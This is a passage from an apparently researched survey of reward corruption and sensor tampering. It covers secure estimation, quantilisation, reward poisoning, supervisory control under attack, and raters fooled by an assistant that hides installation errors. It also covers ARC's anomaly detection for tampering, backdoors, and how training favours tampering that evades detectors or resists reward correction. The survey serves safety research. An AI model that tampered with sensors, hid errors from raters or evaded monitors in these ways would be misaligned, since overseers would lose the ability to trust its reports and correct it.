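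Designers can sometimes assume a substitute. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that similar states have similar true rewards: |R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x,y), where d is a distance between states that the designers choose. A corrupt state then stands out because its observed reward differs too much from those of nearby states. Their algorithm ranks states by how badly they violate this bound and marks them as corrupt, worst first, until the remaining states satisfy it.

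They tested this on a five-by-five grid, with a goal in one corner and true rewards that fell from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far edges. Two other corners had an observed reward of 11 and a true reward of 6. A standard learning agent went straight to one of these corners and collected 73 in observed reward but 48 in true reward. With the detection algorithm, the agent collected 64 in true reward, as much as an agent trained on the true rewards, but it needed 57,000 training episodes compared with about 31,000 for that agent.

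The test works only against corruption that is "spiky", as the title puts it. If every position reading on the cart is 2 metres too high, the observed rewards still rise evenly along the track, so no mark stands out. Smoothness is also a weaker check than a law of motion. The cart's position and velocity determine exactly where it will be next, while a smoothness rule only sets a range for the neighbouring rewards. And the designers have to set the distance correctly without knowing the true rewards.

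### Computing the reward from the estimated state

If the task concerns a physical plant, designers can reintroduce the physical law by estimating the plant's state from several sensors and computing the reward from that estimate, instead of collecting several reports of the reward. All the results on false sensors then apply to the reward.

Suppose the cart's reward is 1 − |10 − position|/10, with position in metres. The cart has three position sensors, each accurate to 1 centimetre unless spoofed, and an attacker can spoof at most one. When the cart is standing still, its estimated position is off by at most 2 centimetres, whatever the spoofed sensor reports. The reward changes by at most 0.1 per metre, so the reward calculated from that estimate is off by at most 0.002.

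Estimating the state can also tolerate attacks that a vote on rewards can't. Suppose a spring pulls the cart towards 0 metres, and the cart has two position sensors and one velocity sensor. At any one moment, only the two position sensors could supply a reward, so if one of them is false, the vote is tied. But over time, because of the spring, the velocity readings also reveal the position, so the state can be determined from any one sensor. An estimator with a true record of what the motor did can therefore correct for an attack on one sensor.

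Research on reward includes a similar idea. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. One remedy, which Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to compute the reward from the agent's belief about the state of the world instead of from its latest observation. That belief would also draw on the car's earlier observations, which would still indicate that it was far from its destination.

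The remedy depends on two conditions. The first is that the reward function interprets the belief correctly, which is difficult if the belief is a list of numbers inside a learned model. One version of a model might store 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first version would reward the opposite of the intended behaviour in the second. A secure state estimator doesn't have this problem, because its output is a position in metres and a velocity in metres per second.

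The other condition is that the observations sometimes reveal the truth. In one example from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area, and it can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The camera's view is clear at the start, and the agent can clear the lens later, so a model trained to predict what the camera will show can predict better by keeping track of the real diamonds. The cart has an exact version of this condition, which is that the plant must remain observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

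This approach also removes Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the agent always knows which state it is in. They list a hidden or corrupt state signal as an open question. A false satellite signal would corrupt both the reward and the agent's knowledge of where it is, and secure state estimation is designed for that case.

A secure estimate can only correct errors in measurement. In the boat race, the game's program had the boat's exact position, and the score still rewarded circling because the designers had chosen to count targets. Other tasks have no suitable plant model. Everitt and colleagues mention a cleaning robot, for which cleanliness is hard to measure. No known matrix A describes how cleanliness changes.

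### Choosing at random among good options

An agent with neither decoupled feedback nor a plant model can still reduce the damage by optimising less hard. Everitt and colleagues adapt Jessica Taylor's idea of quantilisation. The agent explores every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. The house robot would find many ways to get a high reward and would probably pick one that doesn't involve the shower.

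The theorem assumes that high rewards are common, so that at least (1 − δ)N of the N states pay δ or more. At most q of the states on the agent's list are corrupt, and in the worst case these pay nothing. The average true reward is therefore at least

δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)N)).

This is largest when δ = 1 − √(q/N), which gives an average regret of at most

1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the bound is about 0.06, whereas an agent that always picks the state it considers best can have a regret close to 1. If 10% are corrupt, the bound is about 0.53, and at 50% it is 0.91. The guarantee weakens steadily as corruption increases, without the sharp threshold that applies to false sensors, and the true reward remains unidentified throughout.

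Randomness helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones with the highest observed reward. Many learning agents choose random actions some of the time, but if most actions lead to the corrupt state, a random action probably will too. Quantilisation avoids this problem by choosing randomly among states instead.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard method that learns the value of each action and mostly takes the best one. Its softmax version takes higher-valued actions more often than lower-valued ones. For comparison, the last row gives the average true reward for an agent that chooses evenly among the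 goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even choice | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning had an observed reward of about 0.92 in every case because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilising agents did roughly as well as they would have by choosing evenly among the tiles the threshold admits. With one goal tile they did worse, especially at the higher thresholds. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, so in theory the threshold δ should have made no difference. The agents in these runs evidently didn't choose evenly.

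Results also vary widely between runs, which the averages don't show. An agent that picks one tile and stays there gets either about 0.9 or nothing, and with four goal tiles the standard deviation between runs was still more than 0.3. That much variation may be acceptable for a game but not for a machine that can do serious harm in a bad run.

In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues expect that a quantilising agent could choose among many winning strategies with little loss. But somebody has to set the threshold, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the corresponding setting in Taylor's version as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, while the risk grows until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. Taylor's version also needs a trusted distribution of actions to draw from, and it is unclear where that would come from.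 Everitt and colleagues give a version for agents that can't stay in one state, but they say it is unsuitable for practical use because it has to evaluate every possible policy.

### Limiting the total amount of corruption

Separate research in reinforcement learning assumes an outside attacker who can change the rewards in each round and, in some versions, how the environment responds to actions. Researchers limit the sum of these changes over all T rounds, called Γ, and study how the agent's regret grows with it. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) gave early results of this kind.

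Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reached a regret of about

√T + Γ

for environments with a finite number of states, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. This matches the best that any algorithm can do in the worst case. Their agent doesn't need to know Γ. It runs several algorithms side by side, each of which assumes a different amount of corruption, and compares how well they do. Over a million rounds with a total corruption of 5,000, the formula gives a regret of 6,000, or 0.006 per round. An earlier bound of √T + Γ² would give about 25 million, which is no use because the regret can't exceed a million.

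This doesn't contradict the negative results of Everitt and colleagues. Wei and colleagues measure the corruption in each round by the worst change anywhere in the environment, whether or not the agent goes there. A shower that always gives a reward of 1 instead of 0 therefore adds 1 to Γ in every round, so Γ is as large as T and the bound allows the largest possible regret. Assuming a corruption budget is reasonable when an attacker interferes occasionally, but a permanently false reward exceeds any budget small enough to give a useful guarantee.

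If the corruption comes and goes, the agent can treat repeated visits to the same state as separate sources. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies a case in which a biased coin flip at each step determines whether the agent gets a genuine reward or one the attacker chooses freely. If the attacker chooses clearly less than half the time, most rewards from each state will be genuine in the long run. Their mean could still be far off, because a single false reward can be any size, but their median would stay within the range of the genuine values.

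The guarantees also depend on when the attacker acts. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes a weak attacker, who must commit to the changes before the agent chooses an action, from a strong one, who sees the action first. It considers bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among the same options and its choices have no later consequences, and it assumes that the agent knows the budget. According to *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024), no algorithm that doesn't know the budget can keep the regret proportional to the total corruption for every budget at once. An agent without this knowledge can assume a budget of √T, but its regret may then grow with Γ².

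*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same approach to agents that learn from people's judgements, some of them corrupted. Its algorithm also needs a valid upper bound on the total corruption. The agent optimizes for the worst share α of outcomes, and the damage from corruption grows in proportion to Γ/α. That term is therefore 20 times as large for an agent that guards against the worst 5% of outcomes as for one that optimizes only the average.

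An attacker who can change the rewards only slightly in total can still take control of many learners. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who leaves the rewards alone when the agent does what the attacker wants, and lowers them when it does anything else. The agent soon stops doing anything else, so the attacker rarely has to change a reward, and the average change per round falls towards zero.

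Some environments resist this attack because their rewards are connected. Suppose the agent knows that the rewards of two actions are θ × 0.5 and θ × 1, where θ is unknown. If θ is 0.8, the rewards are 0.4 and 0.8. An attacker who wants the agent to prefer the first action has to leave its reward at 0.4 to avoid tampering every round. But a reward of 0.4 tells the agent that θ is 0.8, so the second action still looks better. If the two rewards were unrelated, the attacker could lower the second one.

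Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this into an exact test for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The test uses optimisation to look for false rewards that make the attacker's policy strictly best while leaving the rewards along that policy unchanged. An attack can succeed with little tampering if and only if such rewards exist. The linear structure limits which false rewards can fit together, partly as the laws of motion limit false sensor readings. When the researchers learned approximate linear features for more realistic environments, the test's predictions agreed with how hard the environments were to attack, but they caution that a guarantee for the approximation may not hold for the environment itself.

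## Can a task specification written over sensor readings rule out tampering?

A computer can check a task specification written over sensor readings only against the observation trace, the sequence of readings recorded over time, and two different runs can produce the same trace. This limits designers who try to forbid sensor tampering in the specification itself. For the cart, they could start from "reach the 10-metre mark and never exceed 3 metres per second" and add conditions on the readings meant to expose tampering, but the computer could still check those conditions only against the trace.

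### Two runs with one trace

On the cart with two position sensors and a velocity sensor, an agent can make two different runs give the same readings by adding 5 metres to both position readings in one of them. A cart that starts at 5 metres and rolls at 1 metre per second reaches the 10-metre mark after five seconds. With the position readings shifted, a cart that starts at 0 metres and rolls at the same speed gives the same readings but ends at 5 metres.

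Let O(w) be the trace that a run w produces, and let φ be the specification, which turns a trace into a verdict. Then

if O(w) = O(w′), then φ(O(w)) = φ(O(w′)).

This holds whether φ is a logical formula, an automaton, a reward function or a neural network. The designers can accept both runs, which rewards the tampering, or reject both, which penalises an agent that did the task. Randomising the verdict doesn't help, because both runs then pass with the same probability.

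Conversely, if no wanted run shares its trace with an unwanted one, the specification that accepts exactly the traces of wanted runs separates the two. The question therefore reduces to whether shared traces exist, which the results on undetectable attacks answer for linear plants.

Two runs with the same sensor trace are a problem only if they differ in something the designers care about. Here the verdict on the speed limit is correct in both runs, and only the verdict on the 10-metre mark can be wrong.

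Researchers have worked extensively on more expressive ways to write specifications. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) ranks 17 formalisms by which objectives they can express. The usual one, a reward that depends only on the current step, can't express some tasks. For example, if the state records only the cart's position and velocity, such a reward can't express "visit the 3-metre mark before the 10-metre mark", because the reward at the 10-metre mark can't depend on where the cart has been. An automaton with memory can express this task by recording whether the cart has visited the 3-metre mark.

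A more expressive specification language lets designers distinguish between more traces. But even a table that gives every possible trace its own verdict has only one entry for the two runs above, which share a trace. Designers can write "the agent never moves a sensor" in a rich enough language, but the computer needs data on whether the sensors have moved to check it.

More data can distinguish the runs. If the trace includes a log of motor commands showing that the agent rammed the end of the track, even a simple specification can penalise the ramming. As with any trusted sensor, the agent must not be able to alter the log.

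### Swapping the sensors in a museum

*Optimal Sensor Deception to Deviate from an Allowed Itinerary* (Rahmani, Ahadi and Fu, 2023) studies an attacker who is also the agent being watched. Its example uses the floor plan of the Green Vault, a German museum. Each room has a sensor that reports when somebody enters or leaves. A visitor is allowed to take either of two tours, and the security system checks the recorded events afterwards.

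A set of sensors certifies the allowed tours if no forbidden walk through the building gives the same observations as an allowed one. A specification over traces works exactly when this condition holds, and a computer can check it in polynomial time. In the example, the sensors certify the two tours until the thief swaps three pairs of sensors. The thief's forbidden route then gives the same observations as an allowed tour.

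An alteration is deceptive if it makes every walk the thief might want to take look like some allowed walk. Rahmani and colleagues assign each change a cost and prove that finding the lowest-cost deceptive alteration is NP-hard. That result gives the museum little protection, because their program finds exact solutions for the cases they tried, and a thief needs only an alteration within budget, not the lowest-cost one.

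### Blocking an event before it happens

A specification that scores runs only after they finish can't undo a theft. Supervisory control, a branch of control theory for systems that move between discrete states, aims to prevent forbidden runs. It describes a run as a sequence of events, such as "log in" or "open valve". A program called the supervisor watches the events and can block some of them, called controllable events.

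Wakaiki, Tabuada and Hespanha (2017), in *Supervisory Control of Discrete-event Systems under Attacks*, let an attacker edit the string before the supervisor receives it. The supervisor has a list of possible attacks but doesn't know which one it faces. It must allow every string in a set K and no others. They prove that a supervisor can guarantee this if and only if K meets two conditions:

- K is controllable, meaning that no uncontrollable event can turn an allowed string into a forbidden one.
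- K is observable under attack. There are no two allowed strings w and w′ that possible attacks could make look the same, while some next event is allowed after w and forbidden after w′.

The cart illustrates the first condition. If the supervisor can cut the motor but can't brake, the collision is uncontrollable once the cart is rolling fast towards the end of the track. To prevent it, the designers also have to forbid the earlier push.

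The second condition is necessary because a supervisor that receives the same string in both cases would have to both allow and block the same event. The condition is weaker than requiring the supervisor to tell all runs apart, because two runs may look the same as long as the same events are permissible next, just as one push can be safe for several possible positions of the cart.

The worked example is a server with a secure service. It starts in a clean state, where the supervisor should grant access to legitimate users. An intruder can take over by carrying out M exploits in order, each recorded by a separate log. After the last exploit, the supervisor must refuse access and deauthorise the intruder. Deauthorising anyone in the clean state would shut out a legitimate user. The supervisor can't block the exploits, and the intruder may have compromised one log, which would let them add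 false entries or erase real ones.

Suppose there are two possible exploits and the supervisor sees only "exploit 1" in the logs. Both exploits may have taken place, with the entry missing from the second log, and then access must be refused. Or neither may have taken place, with a false entry in the first log, and then access must be granted. The supervisor sees the same thing in both cases, so no supervisor can get both right. The table shows how many different exploits can appear in the logs when at most one log is false.

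| Number of exploits (M) | Different exploits logged in the clean state | Different exploits logged after a full intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0 or 1 | 3 or 4 |

With three or more exploits, the ranges no longer overlap, so the supervisor can grant access if the logs show at most one kind of exploit and deauthorise if they show two or more. Partway through an intrusion, the supervisor can't do either in this model, so it can't make a mistake then.

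If s logs could be false, the logs would record between 0 and s exploits in the clean state and at least M − s in a full intrusion. These ranges are separate only if M is greater than 2s, which is also the rule for false sensors. Wakaiki and colleagues, inspired by the theory behind that rule, prove a general version for attackers who insert or delete entries. K is observable under attack if and only if, for every pair of possible attacks, it remains observable in the ordinary sense after we delete the entries that either attack could affect.

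We have to consider pairs of attacks even though only one takes place. Take two strings that match once we delete the entries from logs 1 and 2. In the first string, replace the log 1 entries with those from the second string. The result differs from the first string only in log 1 and from the second only in log 2, so either attack alone could have produced it.

Testing the condition takes polynomial time, but building the supervisor can take time that grows exponentially with the number of states, and realistic networks of exploits can have more than 300 nodes. If the condition fails, no fixed policy is guaranteed to beat an attacker who knows the policy. Wakaiki and colleagues conjecture that a supervisor should then randomise and accept some probability of failure.

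The theorem is about exact enforcement, which may be more than the designers need. A supervisor that never grants access keeps every intruder out without any logs, but nobody can use the service. *Modeling and Control of Discrete Event Systems under Joint Sensor-Actuator Cyber Attacks* (2022) extends the theory to attackers who also edit the supervisor's commands and looks for the supervisor that blocks as little as possible.

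### Raters who see only part of a run

For many tasks, nobody can write down the specification. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of runs and a program learns a reward function from their choices. The raters also judge a trace, either a log or a video, and use their beliefs to fill in what it doesn't show.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI assistant that installs software packages while the rater sees only the log. The assistant can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log doesn't mention one of the packages, the assistant may have skipped it, or the installation may have failed and the assistant may have hidden the errors.

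Made-up numbers show what training then rewards. A successful installation is worth 6, a failed one −5, and a skipped one 0. Hiding errors lowers the value by 1, and half of all attempts succeed. The rater takes a success message at face value. To the rater, a silent log is equally likely to mean a skipped installation (0) or a hidden failure (−6), so it looks worth −3.

| What the assistant does | Average true value | Average value to the rater |
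|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −3 |

Training on the rater's choices selects the assistant that hides errors, although it is the worst of the three. With these numbers, even a rater who suspects hidden failures will favour it unless they think more than five in six silent logs conceal one. Lang and colleagues computed the corresponding threshold for their version, and in simulations the trained assistant changed its behaviour at exactly that point.

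Too much suspicion also causes problems. In a second example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, and a rater who suspects that the assistant skipped the installation gives the assistant a lower rating. The assistant then learns to prove that it did the work by producing long logs that the rater would rather not have.

Lang and colleagues define both failures by comparison with the best policy. Let J be a policy's average true value, J_obs its average value as judged by the rater, E⁺ the average amount by which the rater overestimates a run, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if both E⁺ and J_obs are higher than for the best policy. It shows *overjustification* if both E⁻ and J are lower.

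They prove that when each state always produces the same observation, and the policy that looks best to the rater isn't truly best, nor the truly best policy one that looks best, the policy that training selects must show at least one of the two. The definitions imply

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be higher, so it has a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. The policy shows deceptive inflation if its E⁺ is higher and overjustification if its E⁻ is lower.

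The argument doesn't require the assistant to intend to deceive. The theorem assumes that training finds the policy that looks best to the rater, so it shows which policy training favors but not how close a particular model is to that policy.

Lang and colleagues prove that a learning program that corrects for the rater's blind spots can recover the true values only up to an ambiguity, even if it knows exactly what the rater believes after each observation and has unlimited comparisons. The rater makes the same choices if we change the values of runs in a way that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation. These changes are like the differences between states that no sensor responds to.

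For instance, a success message looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the rater thinks both cases are equally likely, the feedback reveals only the average of their values. If that average is 5.5, success could be worth 6 with errors shown and 5 with errors hidden, or it could be worth 1 with errors shown and 10 with errors hidden. A program that learned the second pair of values would train the assistant to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the rater.

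In some tasks, including the one with the long logs, the ambiguity disappears. In these tasks, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the values. Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated settings where ordinary training failed. It found the best policy in three, although they attributed one of these successes to luck because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also knew the simulated rater's beliefs exactly, which is never possible with a person.

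*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea of interpreting feedback as a response to what the rater believes happened. It describes an experiment in which people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved because they thought the hand had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A program that accounted for this mistake could treat the approval as evidence that people value grasping. People don't form beliefs about every detail of a run, so the paper models their beliefs as judgements about a limited list of features.

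A rule against all interference with what people see might also go too far. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) proves that an assistant that shares the person's goals must sometimes interfere with the person's observations to do as well as possible. In one case, the person considers only immediate outcomes when making decisions, and the assistant interferes to learn what the person prefers. The assistant no longer has that reason to interfere if the person can tell it their preferences directly.

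### Looking at why the sensors agree

If two runs produce the same trace, an evaluator needs other information to tell them apart. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, looks for that information inside the AI system. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a model predicts what the cameras around a diamond in a vault will show after a series of actions. A planner picks actions after which the cameras should still show the diamond. Some of these actions protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it and feed the cameras a false picture.

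The model may predict identical pictures with and without tampering, but it probably computes them in different ways. Normally the diamond appears in each frame because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the later frame still shows a diamond because somebody designed the fake to look like one. ARC plans to find an explanation of the model's predictions on data without tampering, then check whether the same explanation accounts for each new prediction. If it doesn't, the system flags possible tampering.

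ARC suggests trying this on a small grid with two cameras that report colours and a pressure plate that reports weight. A robot can trap a thief, or it can push diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras and something of the right weight onto the plate. A detector should be able to use the predictor's internal workings to distinguish the two kinds of plan.

Nobody knows whether such a detector always exists. The closest thing to a counterexample in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random a smaller than n and computing the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If the remainder is a, the number passes. Every prime passes, and nearly every composite number fails after a try or two.

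A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass the test for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all divide 560. A prime gives the same result for a simpler reason, since its only prime factor is itself.

Composite numbers that pass the Fermat primality test for every base a hardly matter when numbers are picked at random, but they do matter when somebody searches for a number that passes. For example, no prime above 3 is divisible by 3, so a search for the smallest number above 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes for every base returns a composite number, 561. Similarly, a planner that searches for actions with good predicted readings will find tampering whenever tampering is easier than the task.

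In this case mathematicians can tell the mechanisms apart. The Rabin–Miller test looks for square roots of 1. When n is an odd prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. But 67² = 4,489 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, so 561 can't be prime. ARC worries because people used the Fermat test for a long time before anyone found better tests in the 1970s, and there is no obvious automatic way to get from the Fermat test to the better ones. A training process might likewise produce an excellent predictor but no method of telling which of its predictions involve tampering.

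The post has no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that are known to be impossible to tell apart efficiently. But it gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim would have to hold for every possible computation, and the lack of a counterexample is weak evidence when "distinct mechanism" has no exact definition.

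A related result suggests that the worry is reasonable. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies models in which an attacker has planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the output. A defender with limited computing power can't recognise inputs that contain the trigger when the class of functions is rich enough to let the attacker obfuscate the backdoor. But a mechanism that an attacker hides on purpose is harder to detect than one that arises from ordinary training, so the result doesn't settle ARC's question.

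Experiments on real models have given mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested detectors on language models trained to behave differently in different contexts. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. In EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, detection on non-arithmetic tasks was much worse for a second model trained the same way as the first, and the researchers called the results discouraging.

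If some tampering can't be distinguished efficiently, other safety methods suffer too. Rewarding a model for honest answers about tampering can't teach it to give them if no efficient procedure could produce those answers. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, would face the same obstacle. The Alignment Research Center discusses three ways out:

- Engineers could add and harden sensors until tampering is harder than the task. Safety would then rest on the defenders staying physically stronger than the AI systems. It is also unclear what hardening would cover, since a "reading" may in the end be an entry in a data centre that a successful takeover could overwrite.
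- Engineers could harden the sensors just enough that nobody tampers with them by accident, and then detect plans that try to. But a program that proposes plans might produce successful tampering without distinguishing it from the task, just as a predictor might.
- Researchers could define what it means for a model to "know" that it is tampering, build detectors for that case, and check that their models understand their surroundings well enough. No such definition exists yet.

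Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead the centre, describes its current plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding these explanations is practical. He puts the chance of reaching the most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

### Asking for one sensor to disagree

*Checksum Sensor Alignment* proposes a much simpler method that uses only the sensors. In its scenario, ten sensors watch the diamond, and a powerful AI could hack all of them. The designers instruct the AI to do the simplest thing that makes nine sensors agree and one disagree. If the camera is the one that disagrees, the AI has probably hacked it, since hacking the other nine would be more work. The designers study how the AI did this, fix the weakness and repeat until it can't hack any sensor.

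The instruction avoids the shared-trace problem by requiring a trace that no intact vault would produce. When one sensor contradicts the other nine, the designers know that they are looking at tampering and can examine it. This seems a sound way to find weaknesses in individual sensors, provided that the AI follows the instruction and people can understand what it did.

It is much weaker as a guarantee. If the diamond is replaced with a good fake, the camera and the pressure plate both give their normal readings even though neither has been touched, and an AI told to make one sensor disagree has no reason to reveal that method. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes an extreme version, in which tiny machines take apart the objects in a room and replace them with copies that respond correctly to almost any test. Patching ten sensors individually doesn't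 help against a common cause that falsifies all ten readings.

The same post questions whether visible tampering resembles hidden tampering closely enough to learn from. An AI might commit in advance to an exact series of 50,000 actions, using a device that cuts the AI's power if it departs from them. Changing one action would then stop the tampering instead of exposing it, so the designers would find no partly successful tampering to study. In a more ordinary case, hacking one sensor may take entirely different steps from hacking all ten.

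Cases where sensors disagree can still be useful as training data. According to *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a detector trained on these cases sometimes also recognises cases where tampering made all the measurements agree.

Designers could also keep some sensors secret and consult them only when judging the result. The Alignment Research Center objects that a capable AI might notice the extra sensors, or infer where they are from what the designers have done before. It could then predict every sensor's readings and choose actions that make them all look good. How well a hidden sensor works therefore depends on what the AI can find out about it, and adding more sensors of a kind it already expects may not help.

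## What changes when the agent being trained is the one that can tamper?

The theorems about spoofed sensors apply to a plant only while their assumptions about the attacker hold. Engineers justify those assumptions for an outsider who breaks in, but an agent in training works inside the plant, may get millions of attempts, and receives rewards that reinforce whatever worked.

### Do the assumptions still hold?

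An engineer sets the bound s on the number of false sensors by asking which devices an intruder could reach, but an agent's reach can grow during training. *REALab*, which describes a simulated world where agents can disturb their own feedback, predicts that tampering will become more likely as agents become more capable. The risk also depends on how much contact the agent has with the person who rates its work. A robot that stacks boxes has little, whereas a personal assistant talks to that person all day. The bound is easiest to justify when designers isolate the feedback, for example by keeping a robot in a closed area, away from the computer that calculates its rewards.

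The assumption that the set of attacked sensors stays fixed is a poor fit for an agent, because an agent that can disturb a sensor just by bumping into it can disturb a different sensor every few seconds. If the reward depends on a whole run, s has to count every sensor the agent disturbs during that run.

Independent sources are harder to find when one agent can act on all of them. *REALab* describes an AI system that manages an economy and gets its reward from figures such as unemployment, inflation and national output. The system could influence the surveys and accounting methods behind these figures, so they are less independent than they look. In another example, a company's owners rate an AI manager but learn about the company mostly through automated tools that the manager runs. Ratings from ten owners would then be little more reliable than a rating from one, just as adding satellite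 receivers helps little when they all pick up the same false signal.

The estimator also needs a model of the plant. Designers know the cart's matrices, but nobody has a comparable model of how a user's satisfaction changes over months with an assistant. Where a good model exists, the agent may learn it too, by acting and observing the results. The agent already controls the motor, so once it has learned the model, it needs only access to the sensors to carry out a covert attack.

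All the theorems assume that the attacker can't alter the estimator. If an agent can rewrite the program that calculates its reward, extra sensors make no difference, because the new program can ignore them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a real bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, so a capable agent could in principle set its own score.

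The theory therefore applies best to physical tasks in which designers can isolate the sensors and the computer that calculates the reward, and worst to an assistant whose reward comes from the people it talks to.

### Why training favours undetected tampering

Suppose doing the task earns an average reward of 0.6, undetected tampering earns 1, and detected tampering earns 0. Tampering then earns more on average than doing the task if the detector catches it less than 40% of the time.

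Suppose the agent has ten ways to tamper. The detector always catches nine of them but catches the tenth only a quarter of the time. If the agent chose among the ten at random, the detector would catch 92.5% of its tampering. But training discourages the nine and reinforces the tenth, which earns 0.75 on average, so the trained agent tampers in the one way that usually escapes detection.

This can happen even if the agent doesn't understand the detector. In the example of the cart with two position sensors and a velocity sensor, suppose the agent can tamper with only the position sensors. The only undetectable falsification is then to add the same constant offset to both. An attacker in the theory derives this from the matrix A, but a trained agent can learn it through training because every other falsification raises the alarm and loses the reward.

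One reply is that current agents are far less capable than the omniscient attackers the theory assumes, and that training can reinforce only what an agent tries. Suppose an agent shifts the readings of two position sensors, each by a random amount between −5 and 5 metres, and the monitor tolerates a difference of 3 centimetres. The two offsets match closely enough about once in 170 attempts, which is often enough for training to reinforce the tampering. With five position sensors, all the offsets would match only about once in 2.5 billion attempts.

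Redundant sensors that can't stop an informed attacker may therefore still stop a blind search. They don't help if a single action shifts all the sensors equally. They also help less if the penalty grows with the size of the disagreement, because training can then build on tampering that almost makes the sensors agree.

### Removing the motive

Control theorists take the attacker's aims as given, but the designers of an AI agent choose what it is trained to optimise, so they can try to ensure that it gains nothing by tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna) identifies which designs achieve this.

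By their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. They look for such goals in a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Tampering can be an instrumental goal only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's action, through the thing it tampers with, to the reward it optimises. If designers break every such chain, even a very capable agent has nothing to gain from tampering. The diagram can't prove that an agent has a motive to tamper, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible.

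Their main example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain squares, which switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises its observed reward sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

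To remove the motive for editing the reward function, designers can have the agent judge every plan by the function it has now. At time k, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of

R(S_t; Θ_t)

over future times t, where S_t is the state and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time. The modified agent replaces Θ_t with the current function, Θ_k.

Suppose the cart's agent could rewrite its reward formula, 1 − |10 − position|/10, to always give 1. An ordinary agent would score a plan to do this and leave the cart at 0 metres as earning 1 every second. The modified agent would score the same plan with the formula in place before the rewrite, which gives 0 every second.

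This design creates a problem when people want to correct the function. If the agent anticipates that a new function would change its later behaviour, it has a motive to prevent the correction. Designers can avoid this by making the agent plan as if the current function will govern everything it does later. The agent then has no motive to prevent or cause a change, but it also can't prepare for one. For example, it may push rocks into the goal area and have to push them out again after the correction.

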